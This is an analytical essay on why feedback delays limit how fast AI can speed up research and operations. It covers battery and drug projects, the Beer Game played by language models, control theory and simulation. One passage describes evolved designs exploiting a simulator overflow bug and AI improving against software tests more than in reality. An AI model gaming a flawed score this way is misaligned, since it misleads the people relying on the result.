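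An AI a thousand times faster than the team could instead spend the full 30 days thinking in each round, which would give it 82 years' worth of human thinking each time. Each round would then last 90 days, but if the extra thought cut the project from ten rounds to six, the AI would finish in 540 days, sooner than an equally fast AI that rushed through all ten. Whether decades of thought about each battery test could make four later tests unnecessary depends on how much the AI can still learn from the results it already has.

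Estimates of how fast AI thinks vary widely, but the differences hardly matter for slow plans. Amodei assumes 10 to 100 times human speed, because AI systems can read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about twenty. Others have imagined speeds millions of times a human's by comparing a chip's billion clock ticks a second with a neuron's 1 to 100 firings. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an older blog post, rejects that comparison. An efficient matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a language model, took a chip of that time about 100 microseconds. A large model needed around 200 of them in a row to produce each fragment of a word, so it produced about 50 fragments a second. In the discussion under the post, this worked out at roughly twenty times the speed of a quick typist. Hardware has improved since, but the battery project takes between 600 and 615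 days at any speed from twenty to a million times a human's.

### Thinking during the wait

Thinking and waiting can overlap, although the formula treats them as separate stages. While the cells are in the rig, the human team can reread old data and draft its next recipe. If it could do all its thinking after the first 30 days of study this way, it would finish in 630 days, while the AI would still need 600. Overlap therefore removes most of the AI's advantage without lowering the 600-day minimum.

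A human team usually can't do all its planning before a test because it doesn't know which result to plan for, but a fast enough AI can plan for every result. Suppose a battery test has ten results worth distinguishing, and the AI needs 43 minutes to plan its reply to each. It will have all ten replies ready within about seven hours of starting the test. In 60 days it could prepare 2,000 plans, enough to cover every combination of results three rounds ahead (1,110 plans) but not four (11,110). However, this saves only the 43 minutes the AI would have spent planning its reply after the test, because it still can't tell which plan to use until the cells have finished cycling.

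Preparing replies saves much more when several of them turn out to be the same. Suppose a drug company works out that it will need a new filling line whatever the FDA's letter contains. It can order the line on the day it files its application, because the next step does not depend on the result. That wait then drops out of the plan's serial depth. An AI with time to examine thousands of branches would probably find more of these shortcuts than a busy project manager. But people mostly run tests because the result will change what they do next, so there may be few shortcuts around the most informative tests. (A planner with money to spare can also act on several replies at once and abandon those that turn out wrong, as governments did when they paid for vaccine factories before the trials ended.)

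The split between *t* and *L* also depends on who is planning. Much of a drug company's wait for the FDA is time reviewers spend thinking, as they read the file and argue about it. If the reviewers also use AI, the company's latency falls, but the agency decides whether they do. Faster thinking can't shorten the wait for cells in a test rig in the same way, because nobody's thinking is holding up the result.

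### Amodei's estimate

Amodei has made the best-known attempt to turn this reasoning into a forecast. He imagines an AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, running as millions of copies that can work alone or together, and calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He rejects two extreme views of how quickly it would change the world. The first is that it would solve every scientific and practical problem within seconds or days, which ignores the time it takes to build hardware and run biological experiments. The second is that it would add very little, because data and social factors already set the pace. He finds this just as implausible, since he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very clever people would solve much faster, especially if they could direct laboratory work.

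To find a position between them, he borrows an idea from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. In the same way, he thinks, people should ask what the "marginal returns to intelligence" are in a given task, and what else the task needs. He lists five factors that limit intelligence or complement it:

- **Speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals, machines and people respond at their own pace, and experiments often have to follow one another.
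- **Need for data.** Particle physicists have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead, however clever they are.
- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and governments slow things down, and a well-behaved AI would not break the law or hurt people to get round them.
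- **Physical laws.** A chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimetre, for example.

He expects these factors to hold an AI back most at the start. Over time it would get around most of them, but never physical laws. He also expects AI to help build better AI, but thinks the same limits would reduce the effect on other sciences.

His estimate for biology starts from the claim that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the field's progress. Most are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as genome sequencing and the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks these discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. The same people tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck, and many began as small projects with low expectations. Most also don't depend on one another, so researchers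 could pursue many at once. At ten times the rate, the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology would take 5 to 10 years.

In "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei doubts that AI could produce a century of progress in one year. He argues that too many things would have to work the first time, including animal experiments and the design of microscopes and laboratories. Experiments take time, and scientists must repeat them some "irreducible" number of times to learn what they cannot deduce. Yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which at the upper end is the same average speed as 100 years in one. The longer period allows more rounds of experiments. If one round of animal experiments takes three months, only four fit in a year, even if millions of AI copies run more experiments in each round. Forty rounds fit in a decade.

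Amodei calls all this a guess, and he doesn't count the rounds that any particular discovery needed. That count matters for his example of CRISPR. Biologists had known of the system in bacteria since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei takes this as time that better thinkers would have saved. But biologists first had to find out what the system did, and no experiment showed that it protects bacteria from viruses until 2007. Faster thinking would directly shorten the part of those 25 years spent waiting for somebody to have the idea, but not the part spent on the experiments that made the idea possible.

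Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks the forecast is too cautious. In a comment on Amodei's essay, Greenblatt asked how anyone could be confident that there are no ways to speed up or get around most of these bottlenecks, when AIs would do many times more intellectual labour than civilisation has ever devoted to any topic. Greenblatt also objected that Amodei seems to assume AIs will stay only a bit smarter than the smartest humans for the whole 5 to 10 years, without explaining why.

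This objection concerns the size of *n* and *L*, not the formula. Greenblatt is right that nobody has shown the remaining waits to be unavoidable. The mRNA vaccines, for example, eliminated months of growing cells. But some minimum wait may still exist, and the mRNA method took decades to develop. Amodei agrees that intelligence eventually finds ways around obstacles. The two differ over how many rounds of experiments those workarounds would need, and neither gives a number.

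### A century of progress in a decade

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse reach a similar speed-up from economic growth theory. Their model in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* relates the growth rate of technology, *g*, to the amount of research effort, *S*, and the level that technology has already reached, *A*:

*g* is proportional to *S*^0.75 / *A*^2.4.

The exponent on *S* is below one because researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate each other, so doubling their number doesn't double progress. Dividing by *A* accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Between 1930 and 2020 the effective number of researchers grew about twentyfold while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate.

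To get a century's progress in a decade, *g* has to be ten times higher. Effort must first jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. To keep up that pace as ideas get harder, effort must then grow by 40 percent a year, ten times the usual 4 percent, and so multiply by about 29 over the decade. The total increase is 21.5 × 29, or about 620-fold. If effort grows smoothly instead of jumping, it has to double roughly every year, or increase about a thousandfold in ten years.

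That version of the model treats research as pure thinking. To allow for experiments, laboratories and equipment, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the requirement by another factor of ten, to 10,000. They then compare it with how much AI research effort might grow in the decade after AI matches human researchers. They expect that effort to grow about fivefold a year even if the companies could no longer make their training runs bigger. Over the decade, that comes to a factor of ten million, which is a thousand times the requirement.

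The weak point is the extra factor of ten, which MacAskill and Moorhouse assume as a cautious allowance and don't derive from any count of experiments. They also assume that enough additional thought can make up for slow experiments, but in the battery project more thinking can bring the total below 600 days only by removing or shortening a test. The economist Philip Trammell suggested a different model, based on tasks that researchers cannot do in parallel, in which a ten-million-fold increase only just gives the tenfold speed-up. MacAskill and Moorhouse do have reasons for optimism. AIs could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on choosing and designing the best experiments, and investors would have a strong incentive to pay for more experiments.

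They also argue that overall progress depends on the average across all fields rather than on the slowest ones, so enough progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could add up to a century's worth even if medicine and particle physics made none.

This works for a total but not for a project whose steps must all succeed. A company that designs a drug in an afternoon still has to test it, and a century's worth of new theorems would not change that. In *Science at the Frontier*, a study of how scientists use ChatGPT, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) warn that gains in some research tasks may do little for science as a whole if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks. An AI pursuing its own goal is in the same position as the drug company. The average pace of human knowledge matters to it only where a discovery lets it skip a slow step in its plan.

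### Proofs and laboratory experiments in 2026

If waiting sets the limit, AI should speed up fields with quick checks much more than fields with slow ones. By late 2026 there was some evidence to test this. Mathematics comes closest to having no feedback delay. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) treats mathematics and parts of theoretical computer science as an early view of what happens when searching for, developing and checking ideas can all run at machine speed. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) attributes much of the gain in mathematics to formal languages such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It predicts similar gains in other fields only if they, too, remove the delays in checking results.

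On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. According to the Xena Project, a group that promotes computer-checked mathematics, about 45 percent of the papers came with code that a computer could check. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error. By contrast, a drug company may wait most of a year to hear about a mistake in its application.

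The manuscripts show that very fast thinking can produce results quickly when ideas can be tested almost immediately. Waiting isn't the only obstacle, though, because the model made progress on about one problem in eleven and no slow experiment was holding up the rest. People also still had to check the papers that came without code, so parts of mathematics now have a backlog of papers to check. The total also doesn't show how many rounds it would take to develop a battery or a drug.

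*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists. They said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that about 44 percent said the main bottleneck in their research had moved in the past two years towards later stages such as physical experiments and data collection. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) likewise names the validation of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for science funders.

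Amdahl's law predicts this result. When only the early steps of research speed up, ideas pile up in front of the slow step. But the survey is weak evidence about calendar time. The scientists reported on themselves, and the researchers recruited them through online panels, which may overrepresent frequent AI users. A backlog also grows when AI produces many poor ideas that nobody needs to test. And a longer list of ideas may reduce the number of experiments a laboratory needs, because it can choose the next one from a hundred candidates instead of ten.

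Some of the new delay comes from checking the AI's output. Codreanu told Hall that among scientists who save time with AI, 89 percent spend more than a tenth of the saved time on this checking, and 46 percent spend more than a quarter. Hall writes that people can check a proof against formal rules, but somebody has to test a predicted protein function in a living system. James Zou, who builds automated virtual laboratories at Stanford, told Hall that the experiments machines can run are still mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

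Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) draws on 207,000 research sessions with the company's AI model. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (2026), Anthropic estimates that AI could take over 27 to 52 percent of the researchers' hours in a new project, with a median of 38 percent, and could roughly double output in statistics and computer science. Amdahl's law gives about the same answer, since someone who hands over 52 percent of the work can finish 2.1 times as much, and someone who hands over 38 percent can finish 1.6 times as much. Full automation might raise output as much as sixteenfold, but Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) notes that laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry. These scenarios cover hours of work and don't measure how much sooner a project ends.

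Thinking can still save rounds of laboratory work when many candidates can be tested at once. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes using Claude to design binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target and often serve as a starting point for drugs. Specialists can spend weeks or months on each target. Claude's designs worked for 14 of 15 targets, although only 22 to 35 percent of the individual designs bound. Nobody could have predicted which designs would fail, but because a laboratory can test many together, a success rate of one in four is enough to find a binder in a single round. Binding is only an early step towards a drug, and the later steps involve much longer waits.

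Anthropic's search for new enzymes stopped at an earlier point. In September 2026 the company announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR. CNN reported in October that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the finding was essentially the same as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more closely than Anthropic suggested. If so, the discovery took more thinking than the agents did in those 21 hours. Anthropic said that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them.

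Either way, the agents were searching data that biologists had already collected, so they had nothing to wait for. In early October nobody yet knew what the enzymes do. To find out, biologists will probably have to put the genes into living cells and watch what changes, as they did with CRISPR. They took about twenty years to work out what CRISPR does after first seeing it, but biologists now have far better tools and know what a bacterial defence system looks like. A few weeks without an answer is too short to tell how much of the twenty years was unavoidable.

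## What delay does to the correction of errors

The time formula applies to an agent that waits to see the result of each action before acting again. Delay only slows such an agent down. Many tasks don't allow the agent to wait, though. A shop has to order stock every day, and a central bank has to set an interest rate while its last change is still working through the economy. An agent in that position acts on old information. It may correct the same error twice, or see a result without being able to tell which of its actions caused it.

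### Correcting errors from an old report

Suppose an AI runs a warehouse that supplies a shop. The regular deliveries match the shop's sales, but one day an accident leaves the shop 10 crates short. Each day the AI reads a report of the shop's stock and sends a fraction *k* of the shortage it finds there, which arrives by the next morning. If the report shows a surplus, the AI takes crates back by the same rule. The report is *d* days old. Writing *e*(*t*) for the shortage on day *t*,

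*e*(*t* + 1) = *e*(*t*) − *k* × *e*(*t* − *d*).

With an up-to-date report and *k* = 1, the AI ends the shortage in a day. If the report is one day old, the AI sends nothing on day 0, when the shop is 10 crates short, because it is reading about the day before. On day 1 it reads about the 10 missing crates and sends 10, which end the shortage on day 2. But the report it reads on day 2 describes day 1, so it sends another 10, and on day 3 the shop has 10 crates too many. The AI reads about this surplus on day 4 and takes 10 crates back. On day 5 it is still reading about a surplus, so it takes back another 10, which leaves the shop 10 short on day 6. The cycle then repeats forever, even if there are no more accidents.

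Levin and May (1976), in *A note on difference-delay equations*, established that the shortage dies away only if *k* is above zero and below

2 × sin(π / (2(2*d* + 1))).

The limit on *k* is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one day, 0.62 with two days and about 0.35 with four. At the limit, the shortage rises and falls in a cycle that neither grows nor shrinks. In a smooth wave, the rate of change at any moment is proportional to minus the height a quarter of a cycle earlier. With a delay of *d* days, the AI's correction changes the shortage between day *t* and day *t* + 1, on average half a day after *t*, and is proportional to minus the shortage *d* days before *t*. The cycle therefore sustains itself when *d* + ½ days make a quarter of a cycle, so a full cycle lasts 4*d* + 2 days. The largest daily change in a wave of that length is 2 × sin(π/(4*d* + 2)) times its peak height, which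 is the limit on *k*. With a larger *k*, every swing is bigger than the last.

With a report four days old, sending half of the reported shortage is already too much, as these figures for the shortage show (a minus sign means a surplus):

| Day | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 9.2 |
| 7 | −5 | 7.6 |
| 10 | −17.5 | 5.3 |
| 15 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| 19 | 28.8 | 1.3 |

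With a four-day delay, the AI sends five crates a day for five days because each day's report still shows the original shortage. To avoid overshooting, it can send at most about 8% of the reported shortage each day (*k* = 0.08), and the shortage then takes 21 days to fall below one crate. Without the delay, the repair would take one day.

Acting more often hardly helps. If the AI reads reports and ships crates every hour, a four-day delay becomes 96 steps, and the limit on *k* falls to 1.6 percent of the shortage per hour. That is about 39 percent a day, compared with 35 percent when it acts daily. Acting every second would raise the daily limit by less than half a percentage point.

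### Disturbances that change faster than the news

Control engineers, who design systems such as autopilots and thermostats, have a general rule that a feedback loop with a delay of θ can correct disturbances only up to a frequency of about 1/θ, in radians per unit of time. Schuster (2025), in *Multivariable Robust Control*, derives the rule from an ideal controller that makes exactly the right correction, but late by θ. If the disturbance is a wave with period *P*, this controller leaves an error with 2 × sin(πθ/*P*) times the original amplitude.

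Suppose a company needs a month to learn of a change in demand and respond to it. Even an ideal controller would remove only about 90 percent of a swing that takes five years, about half of one that takes a year, and none of one that takes six months. It would double a swing that takes two months, because each correction would arrive just as demand had reversed. Schuster adds that a controller with information about the future can escape the limit, as when a robot arm follows a path its programmers laid down in advance. An ice-cream maker can likewise raise production before summer, because it can foresee the rise in demand.

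A feedback loop that corrects errors faster is more vulnerable to delay. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a delay reduces a loop's safety margin by the delay multiplied by the speed at which the loop corrects errors, so a loop that corrects twice as fast loses twice as much margin to the same delay.

Delay is most dangerous in systems where an error grows if nobody corrects it, such as a stick balanced on a fingertip. In *Feedback Fundamentals*, Åström (2020) calculates that a person whose nerves take 0.07 seconds to respond can reliably balance only a stick longer than about half a metre, since shorter sticks fall too quickly. A camera and motor with a delay of 0.02 seconds could balance a 4-centimetre stick. In his calculation, the delay must be less than about half the time a small error takes to double. Middleton and Miller (2007), in *On the Achievable Delay Margin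 Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*, proved that a controller with a fixed linear rule can tolerate delay in such systems only up to a limit. Beyond it, correcting more slowly and gently does not help, because the error grows faster than the correction.

### Keeping track of pending actions

The warehouse AI could have avoided its mistake by subtracting the crates it had already sent from the reported shortage. With a four-day-old report, it would learn of the 10 missing crates on day 4 and send 10. On day 5 the report would still show 10 missing, but the AI would subtract the 10 it had sent, which the report didn't yet reflect, and send nothing. The shortage would end on day 5 and stay at zero.

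In 1957 the engineer Otto Smith turned this idea into a controller, now called the *Smith predictor*. It runs a model of the system alongside the real one and acts on the model's estimate of the present state, so it does not have to wait for the effect of its last action to appear. When a measurement arrives, the controller compares it with the model's prediction for the time of the measurement and uses the difference to correct its estimate.

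A Smith predictor with a perfect model avoids double correction, but it still can't respond to a disturbance before news of it arrives, so the shop goes without its 10 crates for five days. Suppose thieves also take one crate a day and the AI's model does not include the thefts. If the AI sends enough crates to cover the whole shortage it calculates, the actual shortage settles at five crates, because the AI is always unaware of the most recent thefts. An AI that inferred the thefts from this shortage could send extra crates to offset them, but it would need several days of reports to tell a steady loss from a run of bad luck.

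Errors in the model bring the instability back. Suppose the AI believes the report is three days old when it is four. On day 4 it sends 10 crates, as before. On day 8 it assumes the figures already include those crates, but the report describes day 4, before they arrived, and still shows 10 missing. The AI concludes there is a new shortage and sends 10 more. From then on it alternates between sending too much and taking too much back. The shop is 10 crates over on day 9, 20 short on day 18 and 30 short on day 22.

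The AI can tolerate more error about the size of an effect than about its delay. If it judged the delay correctly but misjudged how much each order would deliver, its errors would still die away as long as each order delivered less than twice the expected amount. This agrees with a general rule from Åström. At frequencies where a loop follows its target fully, the real system can differ from the model by up to 100 percent without making the loop unstable, and where the loop follows its target loosely, the difference can be larger. A planner unsure of its model can therefore reduce the risk of instability by correcting more slowly.

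### The Beer Game

People often fail to account for orders they have placed but not yet received. Sterman tested this with the Beer Distribution Game in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987; published as a journal article in 1989). Four players run a supply chain as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week, every player fills incoming orders and decides how much to order from the next player up the chain. The beer takes at least three weeks to arrive, and longer if the supplier has run out. A case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and a case owed to a customer costs a dollar. The players may not talk, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

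In the beer game, customers buy four cases a week until week 5 and eight cases a week from then on, and no other outside condition changes. Sterman collected 48 games played by students and executives, discarded those with serious bookkeeping errors, and analysed the remaining 11, with 44 players. Orders rose and fell in waves about 21 weeks long that grew larger up the supply chain. A rise of four cases in customers' weekly purchases led to factory orders that peaked at 32 a week on average. Teams first owed their customers large amounts of beer and then had far too much.

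Sterman simulated a simple ordering rule that had the same information as the players. Under this rule, a player replaces what it expects to sell, then adds a share of any gap between the stock it wants and the stock it has. Beer already on order counts towards closing the gap. The average team's costs were ten times those of the rule with its best settings. Sterman found those settings by trying many combinations on the same game, so they contain some hindsight. But a factor of ten is hard to explain by hindsight alone, because the best settings just closed the whole gap at once and counted all the beer on order.

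Sterman then estimated how much of the beer on order each player took into account. The best weight is 1, which counts all of it, but the players averaged 0.34. Only five of the 44 counted more than two thirds. Sterman compares the others to a diner who keeps ordering meals because the first has not come yet. The player running one factory ignored all pending orders and each week ordered 65 percent of the missing stock. In the warehouse model, the limit on *k* is 0.62 for a delay of two steps and 0.45 for three, so a player correcting at 0.65 should overshoot. This player's orders peaked at 50 cases a week, and stock later reached 69 cases, well over what the factory could use.

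Even a player who avoided this mistake would have lost stock because of the delay. When sales doubled, a retailer who reacted at once still saw stock fall by four cases a week until the larger orders arrived. Over three weeks, that uses up all 12 cases of the starting stock. Counting pending orders cannot prevent this loss. A larger starting stock could cover it, but each extra case costs 50 cents a week to hold.

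### Language models in the same game

Language models that choose each order themselves have a mixed record in the game, even though a computer program can keep perfect records of its orders and anyone can write Sterman's rule as a few lines of code. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four positions to language models and compared their costs with those of more than 100 students at Georgia Tech. Without any special help, older models had roughly twice the students' costs, while GPT-5 mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, had costs 33 percent lower than the students'. The best set-up used a small model called Qwen-3 4B, capped what each agent could spend and told every agent what customers were buying. Its costs were about 80 percent lower than the students'.

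But the same model could play well in one run and badly in the next. Over 30 identical runs, GPT-5 mini's total cost averaged 3,927 and once reached 8,644. When Qwen-3 4B faced the same customer demand every time, the differences between runs grew larger further up the supply chain and from week to week, since one odd order changes the stock and deliveries that later decisions start from. Long and colleagues attribute the swings to flaws in the models' ordering policies, such as overreacting to backlogs and neglecting beer on order. They tried sampling 10 or 100 answers to each decision and taking the most common, but the swings remained, because voting removes random slips but can't add a step that the model regularly leaves out. Training the model on the costs of the whole chain reduced the swings, which fits their explanation.

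*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found the same neglect of pending orders in models from DeepSeek and OpenAI, including GPT-5, even though customers' purchases followed a known, fixed pattern. When a stronger model filled one position above the retailer, that position's costs fell but the chain's total costs rose. The stronger model responded more cleverly to orders that its neighbours had already distorted. Letting all four positions see one another's stock reduced the swings.

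*EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) has a language model play only the retailer, while the other three positions follow fixed rules that it does not know. Customer demand shifts during the game. With DeepSeek-V3, costs ranged from 19,400 to 56,100 across nine ways of organising the decision. Having several copies of the model discuss each order gave the lowest cost of the nine with DeepSeek-V3 but the highest with GPT-4.1. Two methods in which the model reviews its own work led to about twice the cost of plain step-by-step reasoning with DeepSeek-V3, but slightly lower costs with GPT-4.1. Extra deliberation therefore had no consistent effect in this task.

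All these models are well behind the strongest of late 2026, which may no longer make this mistake, and a capable agent could write a program to place its orders. The studies show that a model can reason well and still fail to count pending actions, but they don't show that the habit of counting them is hard to acquire.

### Working out which action caused which result

After each game, Sterman asked the players to draw what customers had bought. Most drew a wave that rose from four cases a week to between 12 and 40, then fell back. They were frustrated, and many blamed erratic customers. Few suspected that their own orders had caused the swings, and some refused to believe the true figures. The players also thought better demand forecasts would improve their results, but these would have done little for a player who kept ignoring pending orders. Here the delay both postponed the correction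 and hid the cause of the error, because the surplus arrived weeks after the decision that produced it.

An agent that remembers everything it did can still be unable to tell which action caused a delayed result. Suppose an online shop makes one change to its website every day, and each change affects sales at some unknown point in the following 30 days. When sales jump, any of the last 30 changes might have caused it. The shop could wait 30 days after each change, but then it could test only twelve a year. It could instead keep its records and vary the changes at random, so that statistics can separate their effects, but this requires many more observations. Extra thinking helps to analyse the records, but it can't separate the effects of two changes that the shop always made together.

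Mathematicians have measured the effect of delay in a simpler case, where the learner knows which action each late result belongs to. They measure it by *regret*, the difference between the learner's total reward and what it would have received by making the single best choice every time. In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) found that delay adds to regret in stochastic problems, where results vary randomly around fixed averages, and multiplies it in adversarial problems, where results may change in any way, even as if an opponent were choosing them.

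A shop might choose between two suppliers each day and learn 30 days later how well each choice turned out. If one supplier is worth $10 a day more on average, the delay costs the shop up to about $300, because it makes about 30 choices before it learns the result of the first. This loss is the same whether the shop runs for one year or twenty, so a business that plans to run for long enough can almost ignore it.

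In the adversarial case, the shop can never learn for certain which supplier will be better, because past results don't determine future ones. One way to cope is to run 31 copies of a learning program in turn, each making the decision every 31st day. Every copy then knows the result of its last choice before it chooses again. The regret of a good learning program grows with the square root of the number of choices it makes. Over *T* days, each copy makes *T*/31 choices, so the total regret is proportional to 31 × √(*T*/31), which is √31 × √*T*. The delay multiplies the regret by √31, or about 5.6. If the shop could have guaranteed to lose no more than $1,000 without the delay, it can now guarantee only to lose no more than $5,600, and the gap widens the longer the shop stays open. Later work, such as *Adaptive Hedging under Delayed Feedback* (2019), studies learners that divide their trust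 among several advisers under the same kind of delay.

These guarantees cover the worst case, which real suppliers rarely produce. But a competitor who responds to what the shop does is closer to the adversarial problem than to the stochastic one, and so is a fraudster who changes tactics when a bank changes its rules.

### Lessons that arrive out of date

The delay costs the shop $300 only once if the same supplier remains the better one. Suppose instead that which supplier is better changes now and then, and the shop always follows its latest report. After every change, the shop uses the wrong supplier for 30 days before it finds out, and loses another $300. If the change comes once a year, the shop is wrong on about 8 percent of days. If it comes every 60 days, the shop is wrong half the time, which is no better than tossing a coin. If it comes every 30 days, the shop is wrong every day,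 because each report describes a situation that has just ended.

How much a delay matters depends on how long the lesson stays true. Five-year-old results from a drug trial are still useful because human bodies work the same way as before, but a price that worked last month may already be useless because rivals have matched it. An agent can sometimes predict such changes, but only if they follow a pattern. If two suppliers took turns being the better one every 30 days, a shop that noticed the pattern could choose the supplier its report did not recommend and be right every time.

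Faster thinking can also make lessons go out of date sooner. If companies use AI to watch their competitors, a rival may copy a successful offer within hours, while the company that made the offer still has to wait a year to see whether its new customers renew.

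## Testing plans in simulation

Simulation can expose some mistakes before they happen in the real world. A Smith predictor uses its model only to account for actions already taken, but a planner can also use a model to test new ones. A plan can fail in simulation thousands of times while the planner revises it, and only the version that succeeds there has to wait for a real result.

In the battery project, ten rounds of 60-day tests take 600 days. Suppose the team had a program that predicted in one minute how a new cell would age. A fast AI could use it to try more than a thousand recipes in a day, and the team would build only the best one. If the program is accurate, the project takes 61 days. If the real cells wear out sooner than predicted, the team corrects the program, searches again and waits another 60 days. Three corrections bring the total to about 240 days, and nine save no time.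 The saving depends on how many real tests it takes to get the program right, a number that Kelly left open.

### Chess and driving

This method works best for board games. DeepMind's program AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, according to a 2017 paper by David Silver and colleagues. It overtook the strongest existing chess program after about four hours. A person playing ten games a day would need 12,000 years to play as many.

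Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compare this with the loop by which self-driving cars were developed. Better software lets a car drive in more realistic conditions, the driving produces better data, and the data improve the software. Yet this loop took more than two decades, because safety concerns limited the size of each trial.

Another advantage of chess is that a simulated game is a real game. Driving is harder to simulate because nobody can write down the rules by which pedestrians, cyclists and police officers behave. Even the cars can behave in ways their makers didn't expect. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes how a group of robotaxis from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, crowded into one parking lot next to a block of flats and honked at each other in the middle of the night. A simulation with only one robotaxi could not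 have produced that.

### Why a wider search finds the model's errors

The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between how a plan performs in a simulation and how it performs in the world. Every model has errors, and a planner that searches for the highest score tends to pick plans that the model scores too highly.

Suppose a simulator's score for each plan is the plan's true value plus a random error, and that true values and errors both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. On average, half of the winning score is then real and half is error. The more plans the AI simulates, the larger both halves become:

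| Plans simulated | Score of the best plan | Its true value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

Searching more still pays here, since the true value keeps rising, but the planner's disappointment grows with it.

A bug does more damage, because its error can be far larger than any real difference between plans. In the late 1990s the computer scientist Robert Feldt used a program that imitates evolution to design a system for braking aircraft as they land. Lehman, Clune and colleagues describe the result in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). Some designs applied a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero, which gave them a perfect score even though the force would have wrecked a real aircraft. If one plan in 100,000 triggers a bug like this, a person who tries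 ten plans will almost certainly not trigger it, but an AI that tries a million almost certainly will, and it will choose a plan that does.

Historical data can mislead in the same way. Epic's sepsis tool looked accurate in the company's own tests partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. That input predicted the diagnosis very well but was useless for early warning. Software tests have a similar weakness. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a widely used coding test. Reed concludes that an AI that improves itself only against such tests would improve more on the tests than outside the laboratory.

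Engineers can reduce the problem by varying the simulator. In 2018 OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a block to requested positions, using about a hundred years of simulated practice that its computers ran in 50 hours. The engineers changed the friction, the weights and the delays from one simulated hand to the next, so that no plan could rely on one particular error in the simulator. The trained program managed about 43 turns in a row in simulation, where 50 was the maximum, and about 19 on the physical hand, where a version trained without the variation managed about one. The method recovered much of the loss, but it protects only against the kinds of error the engineers thought to vary.

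### Real and simulated miles in 2026

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, according to its published safety figures. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) mentions tens of billions of simulated miles, so Waymo simulates roughly a hundred miles for every real one.

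Waymo's early simulations replayed recorded drives, so if the software braked where the original car had not, the recorded traffic carried on unchanged. Waymo therefore uses simulations in which the other vehicles react. In February, Waymo (2026) introduced a simulator built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a huge and varied collection of videos to generate interactive scenes. An engineer can describe events that the fleet is unlikely to meet often enough to learn from, such as a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac or an elephant in the road, and the simulator generates them. According to Waymo, longer scenes are harder to compute and to keep realistic, although a more efficient version of the model helps.

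The company's safety results imply roughly these numbers of crashes over the 271 million miles, compared with what human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |

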